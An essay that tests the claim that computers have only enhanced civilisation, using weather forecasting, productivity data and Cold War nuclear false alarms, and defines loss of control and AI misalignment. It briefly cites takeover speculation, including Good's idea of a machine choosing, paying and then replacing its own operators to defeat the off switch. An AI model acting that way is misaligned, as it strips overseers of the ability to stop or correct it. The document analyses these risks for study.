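# Whether computers have only enhanced human civilisation, and what would have to change for AI to end it

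## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A computer is a machine that stores information and carries out instructions on it. The first electronic computers ran in the 1940s, mostly for codebreaking and military calculations. Banks, hospitals, power grids and telephone networks now depend on computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that aims to build machines that can do what otherwise takes human thought, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a week's work. People often say that computers have only enhanced human civilisation so far, and that AI will do the same because it runs on computers.

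That reassurance mixes a question about the past, whether computers have only enhanced civilisation, with one about the future, what would have to change for AI to end it. Even a perfect record would not settle what AI will do, because the inference from a good record to a safe future (the track-record argument) needs its own justification.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that computers have enhanced civilisation may mean only that computers are amplifiers, tools that increase what people can do, for good or ill, while people still choose the ends. That claim is easy to show and proves little. Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, read five thousand characters a second from paper tape and helped British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German military messages in the Second World War. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we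 ever invent* that Winston Churchill later ordered staff to smash the machines there into fist-sized pieces so that nobody could turn them against Britain. The order makes sense only if an enemy could have used the machines just as well.

Or they may mean that computers have done net good, so that people live better than they would have without them. "Enhancement" properly means this, and a list of useful computers can't establish it. It requires a comparison with a world without computers, which nobody can observe. Barrat makes a small comparison of this kind when he writes that the Bletchley codebreakers probably shortened the war by two to four years. That estimate covers one effort in one war whose course historians know well, and the top of the range is still double the bottom. Estimating the effect of computing as a whole takes far more guesswork. Without computers, people would have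 hired more clerks, built better mechanical calculators and fought with different weapons, and someone has to estimate the effects of all that before working out what computers added.

The strictest reading of the claim is that computers have done no serious harm. Anyone who says that computers have *only* enhanced civilisation is committed to this reading, probably without noticing. A single well-documented serious harm would refute it, whereas computers could have caused many disasters and still have done net good if the benefits were greater. Attributing the harm to the people who used computers as instruments doesn't rescue the claim, because by the same reasoning people also did the good, and computers have enhanced nothing.

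### Partners and successors

The definition of an amplifier requires that people still choose the goals. Even when computers filled whole rooms, researchers disagreed about how long that would remain true.

Some expected people and computers to work as partners. In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep track of how he spent his working hours. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by hunting for data, putting it into comparable form and plotting it. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He proposed that machines take over this routine work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. His model was the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. The engineer Douglas Engelbart had a similar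 view. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described an architect who designs a building while a computer "clerk" works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods, in which the computer was one more tool.

Others expected people to lose control of machines. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, a passage that lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early warnings. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its maker put in. Wiener (1960),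 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Losing to a program at checkers is far from losing control of it. Wiener's stronger argument is that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may understand what it did only after the damage is complete. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, proposed a way machines could outstrip people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine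 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that, as Barrat points out, later writers usually cut.

Both camps could imagine machines that think without people, but they differed about how long the partnership would last and how much to worry about what came after it. Licklider expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and was willing to concede thinking to machines in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but by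 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

### Complements, substitutes and agents

Licklider wrote that some large control systems of the 1950s had already moved from extending the operator to replacing the operator, and that the people who remained mostly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. A machine is a complement if it makes human work more valuable, and a substitute if it does the work in place of a person.

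The same machine can be a complement to one person's work and a substitute for another's. Licklider spent hours plotting graphs and further hours telling an assistant how to plot them. A computer that draws the graphs complements Licklider, who gets to his hypotheses sooner, and substitutes for the assistant. Whether a machine is a complement therefore depends on whose work we mean. The answer can also change over time, because nothing prevents a later program from forming the hypotheses too.

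AI also makes possible agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An agent chooses a step, takes it, examines the result and continues without asking for approval each time, whereas a program that only answers questions leaves the next step to a person. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat being an agent as a matter of how engineers build and deploy a system, without assuming that it is conscious. They also distinguish a system's freedom to act from its competence, since an operator can give broad permissions to a system that handles long tasks badly.

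An AI system is misaligned if it is disposed to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. It need not be hostile. Wiener's example is a bottle factory whose program aims at maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The machinery followed its instructions perfectly, but they poorly expressed what the owner wanted.

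### Three ways for a civilisation to end

Talk of AI "ending civilisation" covers three outcomes:

- Extinction: no living humans remain.
- Irreversible collapse: humans survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a complex civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose meaningful influence over the future.

Permanent loss of human influence, irreversible collapse and extinction do not imply one another. If AI systems ran the farms, power stations and ministries well for ever and nobody could change what they did, people would have lost their influence for good while living in plenty, with no collapse and no deaths. If the systems instead broke down, and the survivors could grow food and govern their own villages but never again make a transformer or a vaccine, the collapse would be irreversible even though no machine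 was in charge of anyone. Extinction would require a cause of death that also reached the villages. It would not require an earlier collapse, since a fast enough plague could kill everyone even if institutions kept working until the final week.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who use much the same three endpoints, are strict about what each one takes to establish. A disaster that killed billions would still fall short of extinction. Centuries of ruin would still fall short of irreversible collapse, unless someone could explain why recovery stays out of reach. They set the problem out in elementary probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the event that at least one of the three endpoints comes about, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

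P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

They offer no figures, but invented ones show how much the catastrophe term depends on Q. If two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, but one puts Q at 95 per cent and the other at 50, the term is 0.5 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second, a tenfold difference. The last term covers endings without such a catastrophe, mainly gradual disempowerment, and dropping it means assuming that its probability is zero.

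### What "uncontrolled" means

An ending is uncontrolled if no person or institution chose it and none could stop it once it was under way. This definition excludes deliberate misuse. If a government used AI to design a weapon and then fired it to destroy its enemies and everyone else, the government would have chosen the ending, and AI would only have increased its power to bring it about. The definition also excludes a voluntary handover. If people who understood the consequences voted to give AI systems lasting authority over their affairs, they would have chosen the outcome, even if many thought the choice foolish.

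Some cases are hard to classify because people choose a step without choosing where it leads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Someone who releases one in the hope that machines will rule has chosen that outcome, but a company that releases one to make money has chosen only the release. Rivalry between states creates the same problem. In 1966 a writer named Cade, quoted by lukeprog, predicted that major nations would face a choice between "surrendering national control to mechanical ministers" and falling under the nations that had already done so. Each government would choose to surrender control, but none would have chosen the situation that left it no better option. If nobody could then reverse the arrangement, it would count as uncontrolled.

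"Loss of control" is a related technical term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording might cover a single model that failed to follow instructions but that engineers could contain at modest cost. The stricter definition better suits questions about the end of civilisation, though it doesn't settle which ending would follow, if any. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the stricter definition, notes that even where regaining control is impossible,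 the result need not be extinction. The term also doesn't specify how control was lost, so a loss of control may be somebody's deliberate choice and therefore not uncontrolled in the sense above.

### Four questions for every case

Weapons laboratories, stock exchanges and chess tournaments have little in common, so it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who chose the goal? People may choose the score that a machine maximises and still get the goal wrong. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

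2. Did the work still need people? Licklider left rare events to human operators, because no one had written a routine for them. While a system depends on people for something essential, they can withhold it. A machine that needs nobody gives them no such hold.

3. Could anyone stop it? A switch is not enough. Somebody has to know that something is wrong, know it in time, and be willing to act. Wiener compared the person in charge of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because no signal comes back about where the limbs are. Good worried about the person at the switch. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. It is a speculation, but it does show that an off switch depends on who is standing next to it.

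4. Could people undo the damage? The size of a disaster doesn't answer this. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that two catastrophes with comparable losses can lead to very different futures, if one leaves the survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild and the other takes these away for good.

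## What computers added to weather forecasting and economic output

Meteorologists can come close to testing what weather forecasting would be like without computers. They can rerun an old forecast with a newer program, or run a new program without satellite data, and measure how much the forecast changes. Weather forecasting is therefore the best-measured part of the case that computers have enhanced civilisation. The economic case covers far more of life, but economists have had much more trouble measuring it.

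### How a computer forecasts the weather

Numerical weather prediction uses the equations of physics to calculate future weather from current conditions. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) traces the idea to the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes, who proposed it around 1900, when there were no computers and few routine measurements of the atmosphere. The equations describe how air moves, how it gains and loses heat, and how its pressure, density and temperature depend on one another.

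No one can solve these equations exactly, so forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and store a few numbers for each, such as wind, pressure, temperature and humidity. From the differences between neighbouring cells, the program works out how fast each number is changing, and then moves it forward by a short step in time:

new value = old value + rate of change × time step.

If a cell is at 10 degrees and the wind is cooling it by 0.6 degrees an hour, a ten-minute step brings it to 9.9. The program does this for every cell, starts again from the new values, and after 144 steps has a forecast for the same time tomorrow. Real forecasting programs use more elaborate rules, but this one shows why they need so much computing. Halving the width of the cells quadruples their number. In simple schemes the time step must halve as well, because the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross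 more than about one cell in a step. The work therefore grows eightfold, even if the number of layers of air stays the same. By 2015 the big centres were solving the equations at about half a billion points per step. A thundercloud could still fit inside a cell, so programmers had to represent its average effect with approximate formulas.

The calculation also needs an accurate starting point. Forecasters take the previous short forecast as a first guess and correct it with observations, a procedure called data assimilation. For a single thermometer the rule is

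corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast),

where K is the variance of the forecast's error divided by the sum of the forecast's and the thermometer's error variances. Suppose the forecast was 10 degrees with an error variance of 4, and the thermometer reads 13 with an error variance of 1. Then K is 0.8 and the corrected value is 12.4, closer to the more reliable figure. Forecasting centres do this for the whole atmosphere at once. ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026) gives the scale at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 800 million observations reach every day. The centre makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments.

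Errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow and spread to other regions. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Bauer and colleagues describe how researchers traced much of the error to a patch of the tropical Pacific with few wind measurements. When the researchers reran the forecast and held that patch close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half. Because some error always remains, forecasting centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. If 40 out of 50 forecasts show rain, the forecaster can put the chance of rain at roughly 80 per cent.

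### From ENIAC to a day per decade

Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann published the first computer forecasts in 1950. They used ENIAC, a 30-ton machine that the US Army had commissioned to calculate artillery tables and that bomb designers had already used. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recounts how five meteorologists arrived in Aberdeen, Maryland, on 5 March and worked for 33 days and nights, punching about 100,000 cards. The full equations allow waves that would cross even a 500-kilometre grid cell in under half an hour, so solving them would have taken more short time steps than ENIAC could manage. Charney had derived simpler equations without those waves, and the team applied the simplest version to a single layer of air on a grid of 19 by 16 points.

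They made four forecasts, each for 24 hours ahead, and each took about 24 hours to compute. Lynch recreated them with reconstructed weather data. In three of the four cases, assuming that the weather would not change gave a smaller root-mean-square error than the computer's forecast. But three of the forecasts were clearly better than that assumption at predicting gradients, which matter more to a meteorologist because they drive the wind.

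The computers' speed mattered more than their forecast scores. Von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to do the ENIAC calculations by hand, which is far too slow to forecast the next day's weather. Two years after the ENIAC forecasts, his machine at Princeton made the same kind of forecast in five minutes. Lynch's laptop took about 30 milliseconds. A group in Stockholm issued the first real-time computer forecasts in 1954, but no computer could handle the full equations until the supercomputers of the 1970s.

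Since then, according to Bauer and colleagues, forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They measure accuracy by how closely the forecast pattern of pressure about five kilometres up matches the real one, after subtracting what is normal for the season. Hurricane forecasts have improved even more visibly. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) finds that the US National Hurricane Center's errors in predicting a storm's position one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent over a couple of decades.

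### How much of the gain came from computing

Satellites improved over the same decades, so computing explains only part of the improvement in forecasts. *Global observations and forecast skill* (Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude, 2005) cites an experiment in which researchers gave modern forecasting programs the observations made in the Northern Hemisphere between 1950 and 1970. Useful forecasts reached about two days further ahead. Because the observations were the old ones, the gain came from better science, better programs and the machines that could run them. In the Southern Hemisphere the old observations were so sparse that better programs would have helped very little, and most of the later improvement came from satellites.

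In *The impact of satellite data on NWP*, McNally (2014) removed all satellite data from ECMWF's forecasting system. Five-day forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere lost about two days of skill, whereas removing all measurements from the ground, ships, balloons and aircraft made almost no difference. Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey in October 2012. According to *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, without polar-orbiting satellites, ECMWF's forecasts four to five days ahead would have shown the storm staying well out in the Atlantic and coming ashore in Maine a day late.

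Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, attribute more of the gain in forecast skill to model improvements than to additional observations. But they studied only years when satellites were already in orbit, and their model improvements include better physics as well as finer grids.

I don't think anyone can add these shares up to 100 per cent, because satellites measure radiation, and forecasters need a model and a lot of computing to turn it into temperature and humidity. The modern satellite era began around 1979, but Bauer and colleagues' curves for the two hemispheres converged only after 1999, when centres had learned to assimilate the satellite data properly. For those twenty years, satellites were already supplying much of the information, but forecasters could not fully use it.

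### AI takes over part of the calculation

An AI forecasting system learns from past weather instead of solving physical equations. Developers train it on decades of atmospheric states until it can take one state and produce a good estimate of the state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each estimate as the next starting point. ECMWF has run such a system, AIFS, as a fully operational service since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

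Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller with AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecasting system, than with the centre's physics-based system. AIFS can forecast rain half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy, a gain that would have taken most of a decade at the earlier rate of progress. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but underestimates their strength. ECMWF released a second version in 2026, and its *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that some of that version's scores were worse than the first's, so the 5 to 15 per cent should not be read as a figure for the current system.

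The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own AI models in December 2025. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), one 16-day AI forecast uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that the conventional model needs, though TechSpot points out that this figure excludes training. NOAA's best results came from an ensemble that combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones.

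Google DeepMind's hurricane model has also outperformed human forecasters. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its track forecasts were slightly more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's official ones up to three days ahead. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September 2026 it was ahead by as much as 30 per cent at five days. Lowry, a hurricane specialist, thinks human forecasters still make forecasts steadier. A model's predicted track can shift back and forth every six hours, and officials can't order and cancel evacuations that often.

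For now, AI forecasts also depend on the older method, because they start from an estimate of the atmosphere from a physics-based system. That may change, as ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an AI system that works directly from observations and is now being set up to run in real time.

None of this has made forecasting harder to control. People choose what to predict, they can check the prediction against the weather within days, and a storm does not change course because someone forecast it. A forecast also has no effect until a person acts on it. An AI system can outperform every forecaster at the Hurricane Center and still be an amplifier, so long as officials decide whom to evacuate. Bengtsson and colleagues describe one weakness in the daily checks. Centres often compare a forecast with an estimate of the weather that the same model helped to produce. Where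 observations are scarce, this makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, and with no observations at all, every forecast would score as perfect.

### Lives saved

There is no reliable count of the lives that computer forecasts have saved. The best estimate for everyday weather comes from *Fatal Errors*, which compares twelve years of US deaths with the forecasts people had received. It finds that deaths rise when a forecast of heat or cold is too mild but do not fall when it is too extreme. Because the two kinds of error don't cancel out, more accurate forecasts save lives. The paper estimates that making US forecasts 50 per cent more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year. That figure can't be used to calculate a total for the past seventy years, since the first improvements may have saved more or fewer lives than further ones would.

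Storm warnings probably account for more dramatic savings, but the computer's share of them is harder to isolate. The cyclone that struck what is now Bangladesh in 1970 killed about 300,000 people or more. Cyclone Sidr, a comparably violent storm, killed about 3,400 there in 2007. In 1970 meteorologists had seen the storm coming and many people on the coast had heard a warning, but they had few safe places to go. Bangladesh later built shelters and organised tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. I think the shelters and volunteers deserve most of the credit for the fall in deaths between these two storms. Forecasts also improved greatly over that period, and better forecasts provide the day or more of notice about the right stretch of coast that an evacuation needs.

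### Cheap computation and the missing productivity

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computing had improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. If the cost of computing fell by a factor of a trillion, a calculation that once cost a billion dollars would cost a tenth of a cent.

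The trillionfold fall in the cost of calculation did not make people a trillion times better off. When calculation was expensive, people saved it for uses such as artillery tables and weather forecasts. When it became almost free, they also used it for entertainment such as animated cartoons. To measure the effect on living standards, economists therefore look at labour productivity, which is output per hour of work.

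For a long time, economists found very little evidence that computers had raised productivity. Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year for work on economic growth, wrote in a book review in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had slowed in the early 1970s and stayed slow while offices filled with computers. One explanation was that computers were still a small part of all the equipment in use. Paul David offered another in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with electric motors. Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had turned, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work.

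Growth accounting is the standard way to test such explanations. It estimates how much each input adds to growth:

contribution to growth = the input's share of income × the growth of the input.

If computers and software earn 5 per cent of all income in the economy, and the amount of them used per hour worked grows by 16 per cent in a year, they contribute 0.05 × 16, or 0.8 percentage points, to growth in output per hour. If output per hour grew by 3 per cent that year, computers and software account for a little over a quarter of the growth. The formula assumes that businesses pay for a computer roughly what it adds to output. The growth left after counting all the inputs is called multifactor productivity, a residual that includes better technology, better management and measurement errors. Computers also contribute to this residual, because chipmakers learned to produce far more computing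 power from the same labour and equipment.

David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, added up both effects for American business. Their estimates, rounded, are:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (per cent a year) | Part due to information technology (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
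| 2004–2012 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Computers did eventually show up in the productivity statistics. Information technology accounts for about half of productivity growth during the boom, and about half of the acceleration. An extra 1.5 per cent a year for nine years leaves output per hour 14 per cent higher, which is a large gain for a whole economy. The 14 per cent is an upper estimate of what the country would have lost without computers, because businesses would have spent the money on other equipment.

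The boom then ended, even though the smartphone and most of the modern internet were still to come. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. It has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since, still well below the rate during the boom.

### How much AI has added so far

There is good evidence that AI helps in individual jobs, though this does not show that it caused the recent improvement. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most.

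Estimating the effect on the whole economy takes several more steps. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers in late 2024 how much time generative AI saved them. Users reported saving 5.4 per cent of their hours. Since most people were not using it, that came to 1.4 per cent of all hours worked, which the researchers calculated could raise productivity by about 1.1 per cent. This is a one-off gain in the level of output, and it depends on people judging their time savings correctly and doing something useful with the time.

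Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, reached a lower figure with a calculation much like growth accounting. He estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, weighted by economic value, and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. I would keep his method, but the inputs came from experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. AI systems now handle far more tasks than those did, so I would not rely on his estimate.

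National figures can't yet show whether AI has raised productivity. The pandemic, remote work and a burst of new businesses also changed productivity, and nobody has cleanly separated AI's effect from theirs. Data centre construction makes the figures harder to interpret because it adds to national output immediately, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.

### What the figures leave out

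National output figures mostly value things at the price people pay, and people pay nothing for a web search. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email. These answers suggest that the official figures leave out a good deal of the benefit. The answers also overstate that benefit somewhat, because living without email is much harder when everyone else has it than when nobody does.

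Free internet services probably don't explain the US productivity slowdown after 2004. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Chad Syverson (2017) calculated that the slowdown had cost the United States about $3 trillion a year in output by 2015, and found that estimates of the internet's hidden benefits fell far short of this.

The figures also leave out harms. A household that buys protection against online fraud adds to measured consumption, although the purchase only restores safety it would have had without the fraud. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. The users became slightly happier, which implies that Facebook had been doing them a little harm. Yet many still wanted around $100 to stay off for another four weeks, which would value the site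 at over $1,000 a year.

An average also doesn't show who lost work or income, and the accounts don't measure risk. If a computer fault produces a false warning of a nuclear attack and an officer decides not to believe it, that year's accounts look the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

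## Computers in nuclear weapons design and early warning

In 1950, ENIAC produced the first computer weather forecasts and simulated a hydrogen bomb. John von Neumann worked on both projects. A hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atomic nuclei, can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs that the United States dropped on Japan, which split heavy ones. Computers therefore increased people's power to destroy cities almost as soon as they increased any other human ability. Thirty years later, computers in the American and Soviet warning systems gave false warnings of attack.

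### Calculating the hydrogen bomb

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, depended on calculation before it had electronic computers. Nicholas Lewis, a historian there, describes how numerical methods replaced many live experiments during the war. People with desk calculators and a set of IBM punched-card machines did the arithmetic, which helped the laboratory field two different weapons in 27 months.

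A fusion bomb was much harder to calculate. Heat, radiation and the motion of matter all change within millionths of a second and affect one another, so physicists had to calculate them together, in very short time steps. They could not start with a small experiment, because no laboratory could reproduce the conditions.

Von Neumann told Los Alamos about ENIAC in early 1945, and physicists there wrote a calculation for it to test whether the "Super", Edward Teller's idea for a fusion bomb, would work. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls this calculation the first practical use of a general-purpose electronic computer. The team had to simplify the problem drastically, but it still took up 95 per cent of the machine's capacity, and the results were largely inconclusive.

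In 1948 the laboratory used ENIAC for Monte Carlo simulations of fission bombs. A Monte Carlo program follows one imaginary particle at a time, draws random numbers to decide what happens to it, and averages over many such histories. The typical error is

error ≈ s / √n,

where n is the number of histories and s measures how much they differ from one another. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes a hundred times as many histories, which is tedious for a machine and hopeless for a person. *ENIAC Tries Its Luck*, a chapter in a history of the computer, describes the programmers working around the clock for several weeks and shuffling tens of thousands of cards in and out of it. Klara von Neumann, John's wife, had done most of the work of turning the plans into code.

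The 1950 simulation showed that the Super would not work as Teller had conceived it. The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett had already reached much the same conclusion by hand. Ulam and Teller found a better approach in 1951. Los Alamos also built its own computer, MANIAC, whose first job was the hydrogen bomb calculations, according to the Nuclear Museum. In November 1952 the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, destroying the Pacific island it stood on.

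It is hard to say how much later the bomb would have come without computers. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in 1953, after people with desk calculators had done most of the arithmetic. Computers probably sped up the development of these weapons and made better ones possible, but a determined state might have built a crude one without computers.

Nuclear tests did serious harm by themselves. In March 1954 an American bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. This harm refutes the claim that computers have *only* enhanced civilisation, even though people chose the goal throughout and could have stopped the work at any time.

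### Watching for missiles

Once the United States and the Soviet Union had put nuclear weapons on missiles, each wanted to know within minutes whether the other had fired. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take far less. People could not collect and compare readings from satellites and radars around the world that quickly, so computers did this work.

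*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the American early warning system after its failures that year. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then looked for the missiles themselves. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, collected all the data in a bunker inside a Colorado mountain. Its computers sent an analysis to three other command posts: one at the Pentagon, its backup, and one at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Those posts also received some data directly from the satellites and from a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

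When something looked odd, duty officers held a conference call. More senior people joined if the threat seemed real, and the president joined only at the last stage. Hart and Goldwater's figures for January 1979 to June 1980 show how many alarms the officers dismissed:

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine | 3,703 |
| Possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 4 |
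| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

The officers held almost seven routine conferences a day. One of the four threat assessments came on 3 October 1979, when a falling piece of an old rocket registered on a coastal radar as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

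### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system, and because the scenario imitated a real attack, NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false.

Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo preserved in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they had direct lines to some of the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches to match those on the screen, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles. The officers concluded in under six minutes that there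 was no attack.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear forces. Others describe a wider response. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that missile crews strapped themselves into their chairs after receiving the warning. This fits Brown's account if the crews acted without an order to raise their alert. Wright (2015) adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their planes, which is much harder to reconcile with Brown's account.

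The accounts also disagree about the timing. According to the headline of a National Security Archive posting of declassified records, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". By Brown's account, everyone should have known by then that the warning was false. Brown was defending a system his own department ran, though he sent the memo privately and listed the system's faults.

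The usual explanation, which Wright repeats, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

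The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington sent a dismissive reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, thought the complaint was reasonable and the reply insulting. He warned that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and found the complacency about them disturbing, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

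### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the night of 3 June from several accounts that do not quite agree. At about 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes into the alarm, a SAC duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, the crews shut the engines down, and then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

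Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers changed in ways they would not in a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. But ten minutes after the first conference call began, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment. This triggered a standard procedure, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

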